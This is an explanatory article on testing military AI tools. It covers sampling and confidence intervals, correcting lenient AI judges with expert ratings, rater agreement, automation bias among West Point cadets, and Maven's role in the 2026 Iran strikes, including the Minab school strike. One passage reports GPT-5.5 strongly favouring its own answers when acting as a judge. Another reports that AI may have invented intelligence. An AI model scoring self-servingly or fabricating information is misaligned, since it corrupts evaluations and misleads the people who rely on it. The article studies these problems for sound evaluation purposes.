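Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of MASH was continuing and that early trends resembled the earlier gains in speed. The Air Force has published no validity figures for MASH. Ohlund also said that battle managers have no authority to order space or cyber operations and instead prepare options for a general. The general would then choose among options that software had written and a battle manager had checked, and might not know how thorough the check was.

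The July 2026 sprint dealt with where to place forces and how to keep them supplied. G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) puts the maximum award at about $36,000 per participant, a small sum for two weeks of a software team's time. A Space Force officer led the crew. Veteran operators on the host squadron's staff, with more than 50 years of combined experience, wrote the scenarios and included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement. Their judgement shaped how difficult the problems were, which could affect every tool.

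Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that new software measured each run as it happened and immediately showed the results to companies and operators. This can help developers learn faster, but an operator who has just seen that a tool halved the crew's time may judge its plans more kindly. The organisers would get more independent opinions by asking operators before showing them the scores. Frost said the data and direct observation supported the view that good software frees some of an operator's attention. As with MASH, the Air Force has published no figures on whether the plans were valid.

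Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems in which crews must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Fuel and range will still rule out some plans, but experienced commanders will disagree about the rest, as medics do about triage. Reporting only the percentage of plans that are valid would hide that disagreement.

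## What a few expert ratings can show about thousands of AI outputs

One tool at DASH 2 produced roughly 6,000 plans for 20 problems. An expert who spent two minutes on each plan would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. Two minutes is realistic for a quick verdict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions, and the median comparison took 127 seconds. A battle plan with routes, timings and fuel would probably take longer.

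The developers would have rewritten the tool several times before experts could finish rating every plan. Experts therefore rate a sample, and testers have to work out how far the result applies to the plans nobody read.

### What a random sample supports

Suppose testers pick 100 of the 6,000 plans at random and experts find 90 of them valid. The best estimate for the whole batch is 90 percent, but a different 100 plans would have given a slightly different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. If testers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

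The size of the batch hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A random sample of 100 plans from a batch of 60,000 would give almost the same interval. Rating more plans narrows the interval, but slowly. Rating 400 takes more than 13 hours and halves the width.

Random selection gives every plan the same chance of being sampled. If testers rate only the plans a company chose to show them, the interval applies only to plans chosen in that way. If crews read only the top few recommendations for each problem, testers should draw at random from those rather than from all the plans.

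An AI may produce bad plans even if experts find none in a sample. If 1 percent of its plans were bad, the chance of finding none in 300 random plans would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Testers who find no failures in 300 plans can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, or 60 bad plans in 6,000. Dividing three by the number of ratings gives this upper limit approximately. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, experts would have to rate 3,000 plans without finding a failure, which would take about 100 hours.

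### Many plans, few problems

Those calculations describe only the 6,000 plans. A commander usually wants to know how the tool will do on next month's problems, and 6,000 plans for 20 problems are much weaker evidence of that than they seem. If the tool has misread the position of an enemy radar, all 300 of its plans for that problem may fail for the same reason, and an expert who has read one of them learns little from reading another.

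Statisticians describe this with a within-problem correlation. It is 0 if plans for the same problem are no more alike than plans for different problems, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose experts rate ten plans for each of 20 problems and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 200 ratings therefore give about as much information as 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent ones. If 90 percent of the plans are valid, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to about 8.

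Rating every output would barely help. With 300 ratings per problem, the design effect is about 91, so all 6,000 ratings give about as much information as 66 independent ones. Testers would know exactly how the tool did on these 20 problems but learn little more about how it would do on a new one. If 200 ratings were spread over 200 problems, they would count as 200. Writing a realistic problem takes far longer than rating a plan, but once experts have rated a few plans for each problem, writing new problems is usually a better use of their time than rating more plans.

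*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements, and the main test covered 1,020 briefs. But there were only ten scenarios, and the researchers rightly treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. The resulting margins of error were about 0.08 either way on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. This was narrow enough to separate the best models from the worst, but too wide to separate models next to each other in the ranking.

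Ratings from the same expert also form clusters, because an expert who is strict about one plan is likely to be strict about the next. Feng and colleagues calculated intervals with their ratings grouped by question, then again with them grouped by physician. A test with 200 ratings from four officers would have only four groups if the ratings were grouped by officer.

### Correcting an AI judge with expert ratings

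An AI judge, a model that scores another AI system's outputs, can read all 6,000 plans. In *WARBENCH* (2026), an AI judge applies rubrics written by experts to military courses of action. But if a judge is too lenient, reading more plans won't correct its average score. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluators typically publish the raw score without a confidence interval.

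Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many machine scores with a few trusted human ones. For an average, the formula is

corrected estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (expert − judge) over the rated sample.

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator".

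In this invented example, the judge passes 92 percent of the 6,000 plans. Experts then rate a random 200 without seeing the judge's scores.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 158 | 24 | 182 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

On these 200 plans the judge passes 91 percent and the experts 80 percent, a difference of −11 points. The corrected estimate is 92 − 11 = 81 percent. The 95 percent margin is

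1.96 × √(0.118/200 + 0.074/6,000) = 0.048,

or about 5 points. Here 0.118 is the variance of the difference between expert and judge, and 0.074 is the variance of the judge's own scores. The experts' 200 ratings alone would give 80 percent, plus or minus 5.5 points.

Having the judge read 6,000 plans narrowed the margin by less than a point. The experts could have narrowed it as much by rating about 66 more plans, which would take them just over two hours.

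The judge helps more when it makes fewer errors. Nearly all of the margin comes from the first term under the square root, which shrinks as the experts and the judge agree on more plans. If they disagreed on only eight of the 200 plans, four in each direction, the margin would fall to about 3 points. Without a judge, experts would have to rate about 700 plans to match that. But if they disagreed with the judge on 40 plans, with the same 11-point gap, the margin would be about 6 points, wider than if the testers had ignored the judge.

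*PPI++* (2023) deals with that case by choosing how much weight to give the machine's scores. In the example, the best weight is about 0.73 and narrows the margin by only about a tenth of a point. The weighting matters more when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on several hundred human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. It used 10 percent of the human choices for the correction and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected judge's interval never contained the true result. The weighted correction was reliable, but its intervals were still 27 to 30 points wide. The 40 to 50 human choices used for the correction would alone have given an interval about as narrow, so judges this weak saved little or no human work.

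The correction depends on choosing at random which plans the experts rate. If they rated only plans that the judge had failed, they would never see the 24 bad plans it passed.

Each new version of a tool also needs at least some fresh expert ratings, because a correction worked out for an earlier version may no longer be accurate. In the example, the judge recognises 158 of the 160 good plans but only 16 of the 40 bad ones. Another correction method uses these two rates, and it allows a correction to be reused if the rates stay the same for every system tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case study with biology exam questions in which they differed. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Reusing a correction learned on one model could make the better model look worse, with an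 interval that made the wrong ranking seem certain. The rates can also change between versions of the same tool, because a developer who fixes its obvious errors may leave mostly subtle ones, which the judge is worse at catching.

### How closely AI judges match experts

In the worked example, judge and experts agree on 174 plans out of 200, or 87 percent. This sounds better than it is, because both pass most plans and would often agree by luck. If the judge passed a random 91 percent and the experts a random 80 percent, they would still agree on 0.91 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 74.6 percent. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes this chance agreement:

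κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.87 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = 0.49.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, covers more than two raters.

The closest evidence to military planning comes from *MA-Bench*. Four qualified planners and an AI judge checked ten briefs against 19 requirements each, for 190 verdicts in all. The planners' agreement with one another was only moderate (Fleiss' κ = 0.42). Where the planners had a majority verdict, the judge agreed with it 78 percent of the time (κ = 0.54). In a fairer comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left out each planner in turn and compared that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The planners' κ averaged 0.52 and the judge's 0.46, so the judge matched the majority nearly as well as another planner did. The researchers had chosen the judge's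 instructions partly by how well they did on these same verdicts, which probably raised its scores a little.

Agreement was lowest on the most serious mistakes a brief could contain (κ = 0.21), partly because a "pass" on those items confusingly meant that the mistake was present. The figure is also rough because it is based on only 22 verdicts.

In other expert fields, how well AI judges agree with experts depends on the task. *PRBench* (2025) found that the best AI judges agreed with experts on professional tasks about as well as the experts agreed with each other (κ of about 0.60 and 0.59). In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work such as extracting facts from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning such as diagnosis, where doctors also disagree. Checking a plan's fuel figures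 resembles the structured work, while judging whether the plan would achieve the commander's intent is more like diagnosis.

AI judges are often too generous when they differ from experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. It scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee noted. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 items. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) suggests one cause. Its AI judge agreed fairly well with medical experts (κ = 0.65), but AI judges relied more on overlap with the wording of a reference answer, which most battle plans don't have, and often missed errors of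 context.

When Feng and colleagues had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons of four AI systems, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. Their average scores on Kendall's tau, where +1 means identical rankings, were 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored lowest. Combining the models into a jury gave a score of −0.07. OpenEvidence, the company that collected the physicians' ratings, makes one of the four systems, but independent researchers analysed the ratings.

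However, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI judges matched the main expert panel more closely than a second human panel did. The second panel scored only 30 cases, compared with the jury's 300, but the result is a reminder that the realistic alternative to an AI judge is a person who can also make mistakes.

### Whether the raters are right

Prediction-powered inference treats the expert's verdict as the truth. The 81 percent in the example is an estimate of the share of plans these experts would pass if they read all 6,000. If the experts err in the same direction, the estimate will be off in that direction too.

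The choice of human standard can matter more than the choice of AI judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes one AI judge that matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority of experts only 51 percent, so a tester could truthfully report either number as its agreement with experts.

Testers should therefore measure how well the experts agree before using their ratings to correct anything. When two physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated the same pair of answers, their scores were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three quarters of the time. But a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five questions, and 0.09 on the question of which answer was easier to verify. The researchers call the higher values "moderate to high", which seems generous. Low agreement can mean that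 raters were careless, that the question was vague or that experts really do disagree, as medics do about triage.

High agreement among raters doesn't prove they are right. Battle managers who learned to think first of a reconnaissance aircraft might all mark down a sound plan that uses a satellite. One check is to mix in plans with faults the testers know about, such as a tanker that arrives after the fighters have run out of fuel, and count how many of those faults each rater catches.

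Raters also need help noticing what a plan leaves out, because a fluent brief with nothing false in it is easy to approve. In *MA-Bench*, about 60 percent of the missed requirements were outright omissions, and fewer than 2 percent involved a wrong or unsupported statement. The experts wrote their list of requirements before anyone graded a brief, so graders could see what was missing.

### What West Point cadets did with an AI's advice

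Experts may also change their verdict once they know what a machine concluded. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured this in an online experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

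Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the last five, which were harder, the picture could completely hide one of the three features.

Participants gave a first answer and then saw advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also said that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. They decided at random whether the advice was correct. Participants then kept or changed their answer. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

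The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in the main analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

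The third and fourth rows are shares of all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, including practice scores and knowledge of AI. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The 44 percent probably overstates how often either group rejected correct advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start and stayed right would count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, because its 516 rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. That total is about 524, based on five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

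Across AI and human advisers combined, cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to cadets, and the public responded to neither the testing nor the type of adviser.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason for the cadets' lower error rate, but say they cannot prove it. The public sample did little better than guessing during practice, so they had good reason to take advice, and adjusting for practice scores may not completely remove that difference between the groups. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time. The results from cadets in a classroom may also not apply to targeting officers at the end of a night shift.

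The design is useful to anyone who collects expert ratings, because it recorded each person's own answer before showing the machine's. Suppose the experts in the worked example had seen the AI judge's verdicts first, and had switched to a pass on some of the 24 plans that they failed and the judge passed. If they had switched at the cadets' rate of 8 percent, the corrected estimate would have risen by about 1 point. At the public's rate of 18 percent, it would have risen by about 2. The reported margin would also have narrowed, because the experts' ratings would have matched the judge's more often. Plans are harder to check than wing shapes, so the real effect could be larger.

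Testers can avoid this by collecting the expert's verdict before revealing the machine's. If the expert then wants to change their verdict, testers should keep both the original and the revised version and ask why. Sometimes the expert will have missed something the machine detected.

Feng and colleagues hid the systems' names, displayed all answers in the same format and put each pair in random order to keep raters from knowing which system had written an answer. They treated ratings of answers with visible citations as secondary evidence because a system's citation style might identify it.

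### Three pilots and 15 answers

Many military tests have only a handful of qualified raters. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) tested a tool that answers pilots' questions from a tactics manual without an internet connection. The tool retrieves passages from the manual, and a language model writes an answer from them. Three models each answered five questions about how a pair of fighters should work together, and three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots, averaging 933 flight hours, rated the 15 answers. The table gives the pilots' average ratings on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate). Fighting Wing, Double Attack and Loose Deuce are ways for two fighters to fly and fight as a team.

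| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage of flying as a pair | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Advantages of Fighting Wing for new pilots | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Weaknesses of Fighting Wing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| What Double Attack changed | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| How Loose Deuce differs from Double Attack in offence | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |
| Average | 4.13 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

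The averages don't show that Mistral NeMo is the best model. Its lead over Qwen totals six rating points across 15 ratings for each model, so changing a few ratings could erase it. Dantas says the numbers are too small to compare the models statistically or to analyse how closely the pilots agreed.

The third row is much more informative. Every pilot gave every model a 3 for its answer about the weaknesses of Fighting Wing. The models differed but shared the same retrieval step, so Dantas suspects that the tool failed to supply the right passages. This is plausible because the tool retrieves five passages of up to 1,200 characters each but gives the model only 4,000 characters in total, so only about three arrive complete. An engineer can check this in an afternoon without collecting more pilot ratings.

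A panel this small can find a fault and give an explanation that can lead to a repair, but it cannot show how common the fault is or what pilots in general think. Even if only 37 percent of pilots held an opinion, three chosen at random would all hold it about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Finding more raters may be impossible. In a second pilot study, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested four Brazilian image analysts and explained that very few people have the training and access the work requires. If only a dozen qualify, four of them are a third of the group and represent it better than four people would represent thousands. The analysts took a ten-question test on identifying electronic equipment, during which they could consult the manual, and scored 10, 10, 10 and 8. An offline AI system scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system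 matched only the lowest of the four scores, although the study's summary describes it as matching the human score. With ten questions, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 49 to 94 percent.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose six of the 6,000 plans would send aircraft to bomb friendly troops. If experts rate a random 300 plans and judge every one correctly, there is still a nearly three in four chance that their sample includes none of the six. If it includes one, that plan lowers the validity rate by a third of a percentage point, the same as a plan that fails because a tanker is late.

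An enemy makes the problem worse, because a sample is a reliable guide only if future situations resemble the ones in the test. An enemy who learns that a certain decoy fools the software will use it as often as possible, and a failure that appeared in one test in 1,000 could then appear in every battle.

Experts can also search for such failures deliberately, in addition to using the random sample. They might start with a list of outcomes that must never happen, such as an attack on friendly forces, and work backwards to the conditions that could cause them. A search program can then find every plan that meets those conditions. For example, after DASH participants found an infrared weapon matched to a target in cloud, testers could have retrieved all the plans that combined infrared sensors with bad weather and asked a specialist to read them.

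The experts can also write new scenarios around a suspected weakness. A random sample of tracks from widely spaced Patriot batteries would probably never have included the false missiles that radars could generate when they stood close together. But an officer who knew how the batteries would deploy in Kuwait could have asked for a test with the radars side by side. An officer who plays the enemy can change the decoys, jamming or false reports after each run to see what fools the software. Developers then turn each failure into a test that they run on every new version.

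*MA-Bench* includes traps of this kind. Its experts put unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures into the scenarios and listed specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The models made about 28 percent of the listed mistakes that the experts considered critical, or roughly two per brief. An AI judge counted the mistakes, and it agreed with the planners least on these items, so the rate is uncertain. But the traps gave the planners particular passages to check.

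Experts who look for bad plans only among those an AI judge rejects can miss most of them. In the worked example, the judge rejects 480 of the 6,000 plans, and about 430 of those are bad. The expert ratings imply that about 730 of the 5,520 plans it passes are also bad.

When experts search for bad plans, testers have to keep the results separate from the random sample. If the experts find 30, that number depends on where they looked, and adding it to the sample would make the tool seem worse than it is. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the tool may be safe or the searchers may have lacked imagination. Testers should at least record who searched, for how long and what they tried, so that someone with different experience can start where they left off.

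## The Maven targeting system, from army exercises to the 2026 Iran campaign

In a war, unlike in a test, someone may carry out a bad plan that no expert has read. The Maven Smart System is software that US forces use to find targets, rank them and pass them to the units that fire. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Soldiers spent years helping developers improve it in exercises. In February 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it to prepare strikes on Iran, one of which destroyed a school.

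### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes how algorithms search the images and highlight possible targets for analysts to review. The software then passes each request from the analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to analysts who examine the damage. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven also recommends weapons, and that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The table combines the two accounts.

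| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Highlights possible targets in images | Analysts review the highlighted images |
| Select | Classifies and ranks candidates, drafts legal justifications | Staff filter out unlawful or invalid targets and set priorities |
| Assign | Recommends a weapon | Staff match the target to a firing unit |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
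| Assess | Stores reports of damage | Analysts examine the damage |

Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop, because a commander has to approve each strike. But the software influences most of what the commander receives. For example, a lawyer who starts from a draft justification reads the case for a strike first and may not look as hard for the case against it.

### Soldiers and developers in the exercises

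The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, shaped Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first took place in 2020 around a table in the basement of the corps' headquarters, and the corps now holds three a year, according to the Department of Defense. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said in an August 2024 conference speech that the original aim was to have AI search surveillance data for potential targets and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). By then the handover took less than a minute, according to Cogbill's remarks in C4ISRNET.

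Each exercise begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched a development exercise in June 2023. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon tried each change. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, could set goals for a cycle instead of fixed requirements. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose approach worked best.

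Company engineers worked alongside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and noting which features they found useful or frustrating. Some went with the corps on deployments abroad. The soldiers could therefore complain while there was still time to change the software, an opportunity Patriot's operators mostly lacked.

In one example from Probasco, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved its performance across different conditions. Checking only that the software was running would not have revealed the problem. Probasco also thinks that contact with soldiers probably led to the intuitive screen layout and a workflow that fits the corps' usual procedures.

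Soldiers also learned when not to use the software, and switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. A log of each time they did this would be valuable to testers, because every entry would record an expert's judgement of a particular software version at a particular time and place.

According to the study, the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. However, the study does not define performance or report how often either cell chose a wrong target. The corps also appears to have achieved this in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

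Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Some accuracy figures exist for the first step, identifying objects. In the corps' evaluations, Maven was right 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. Those figures date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the software that Central Command used in 2026, but the Pentagon has published no newer ones.

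General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged progress by how efficiently the corps could process targets rather than by software milestones. This kept developers working on something soldiers needed. But an exercise with practice targets mostly rewards a team for finding and hitting them quickly. It is unlikely to reveal that a building in an old record has become a school unless someone writes that into the scenario. Kurilla later led Central Command and took elements of Maven there.

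### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Project Maven, the programme behind the software, says it has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

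A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Over the whole campaign, the average was about 342 strikes a day, or about one every four minutes. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one target may need several strikes.

The 86 seconds is only the average gap between targets. Many people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start long before the first missile. If each target needs one reviewer, the average time available is

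reviewers × hours each reviewer works ÷ number of targets.

The staffing figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary for the same 1,000 targets.

| Reviewers | Time each spends on the list | Average review per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | Five 12-hour days | 72 minutes |
| 200 | Five 12-hour days | 12 hours |

Adding analysts does not give more time to a commander who must approve every target. One commander approving 1,000 targets in 12 hours would have 43 seconds for each, however long the analysts had spent on it. The commander could divide the approvals with others, but each person would then see only part of the campaign.

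Some officers argue that people could never do this work unaided. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands an Army headquarters in Europe for long-range strikes, says he would need 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia. *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Carpenter told a conference in December 2026 that the whole convention centre could not hold enough analysts. If each target took one analyst a full day, the job would need 1,500 analysts, fewer than the staff of the 2003 cell. If each took a five-day week, it would need 7,500. The Army may be unwilling to pay for that many, but that is a choice about staff and the number of targets.

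Little is known about how long people spent on the Iranian targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, draws on officials who took part in an internal Pentagon inquiry. They said staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and explain how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. That figure covers preparing the lists and does not show how long anyone then spent checking that the targets were correctly identified.

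According to The Intercept (2026), such checks normally include corroborating the intelligence from other sources and looking at the target, and any civilians there, as close to real time as possible. Central Command has not said publicly how many people checked the first day's targets or how many proposals they rejected. The number of rejections would be especially useful, because if reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the proposals were excellent or the reviewers were approving whatever they saw, and testers could investigate which.

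### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children, while other counts reach 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been inside the base. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, and the school also had a website.

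The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, *The New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding that US forces carried out the strike using outdated targeting data (recounted in Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, 2026). The fuller account in the *Los Angeles Times* comes from officials who spoke anonymously. It is detailed and consistent with the earlier finding, but nobody outside the government can check it against the inquiry's report.

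According to those officials, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike, and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The analyst was right, but the information never reached that database, so planners used a record that still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Similarly, before the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, a battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks and nobody warned the units in Kuwait.

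The officials also said there was less time to finalise targets and there were fewer people to protect civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The team did not review the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved it in planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not compulsory. It is unclear whether a review would have led anyone to doubt the site, but mapping the civilians around a target was part of the team's job.

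A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

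The mission and the Pentagon officials differ on why US forces targeted the site. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that US forces relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials described an old facility that Central Command wanted to hit because it belonged to the Guard's naval arm. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different fixes. Better records would correct a wrong label on a building, while a report about one person's whereabouts needs fresh confirmation shortly before the strike.

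### Whether AI played a part

The officials said that the site went into Maven with its wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The ranking may therefore have helped put the school on the list. But no published evidence shows that an algorithm first identified the school or made the final decision to strike it, and it is not known how the site would have ranked without the software.

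The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir Technologies, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with the company's contracts said users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

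Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began. But software that works as intended can still contribute to an accident if users think it performs a check that it does not. Staff who believed that Maven looked for old records had less reason to look for them. It is impossible to judge how much this mattered at Minab until the Pentagon publishes what each reviewer saw and did.

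Three Democratic senators asked inspectors general in September to investigate reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated location data at Minab. They also cited a report that forces had called off an operation to intercept a target after information that AI may have invented appeared in military intelligence. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

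### The September hearing and the military's account

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from two human rights organisations, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented Central Command or Palantir, so the hearing could debate what approval should involve but was poorly placed to find out what reviewers had done in February.

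Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that AI helps staff process huge amounts of information quickly while people keep final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, says in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and a commander decides. His personal view is that AI was probably not the source of the failure at Minab, and he says people had validated that strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews.

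This account is compatible with the witnesses' warning. If people reviewed the Minab target and still approved a school, their review was not enough to prevent the error. Fecteau also worries that AI recommendations encourage reviewers to agree rather than question.

Supporters of Maven also claim that it makes strikes more accurate and so benefits civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven's introduction reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not show that AI caused it, since the number and location of strikes also change from year to year. But those who claim the benefit should have to provide evidence for it, and the Pentagon holds records that could be used to test the claim.

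### Options the commander never sees

A commander who reads a list of 1,000 targets can ask whether each one belongs there, but cannot tell from the list what the software left out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but discounts them. In the "triage trap", the software has already removed the alternatives, so the commander can only accept or refuse what remains. Training commanders to be more sceptical would not restore the missing options.

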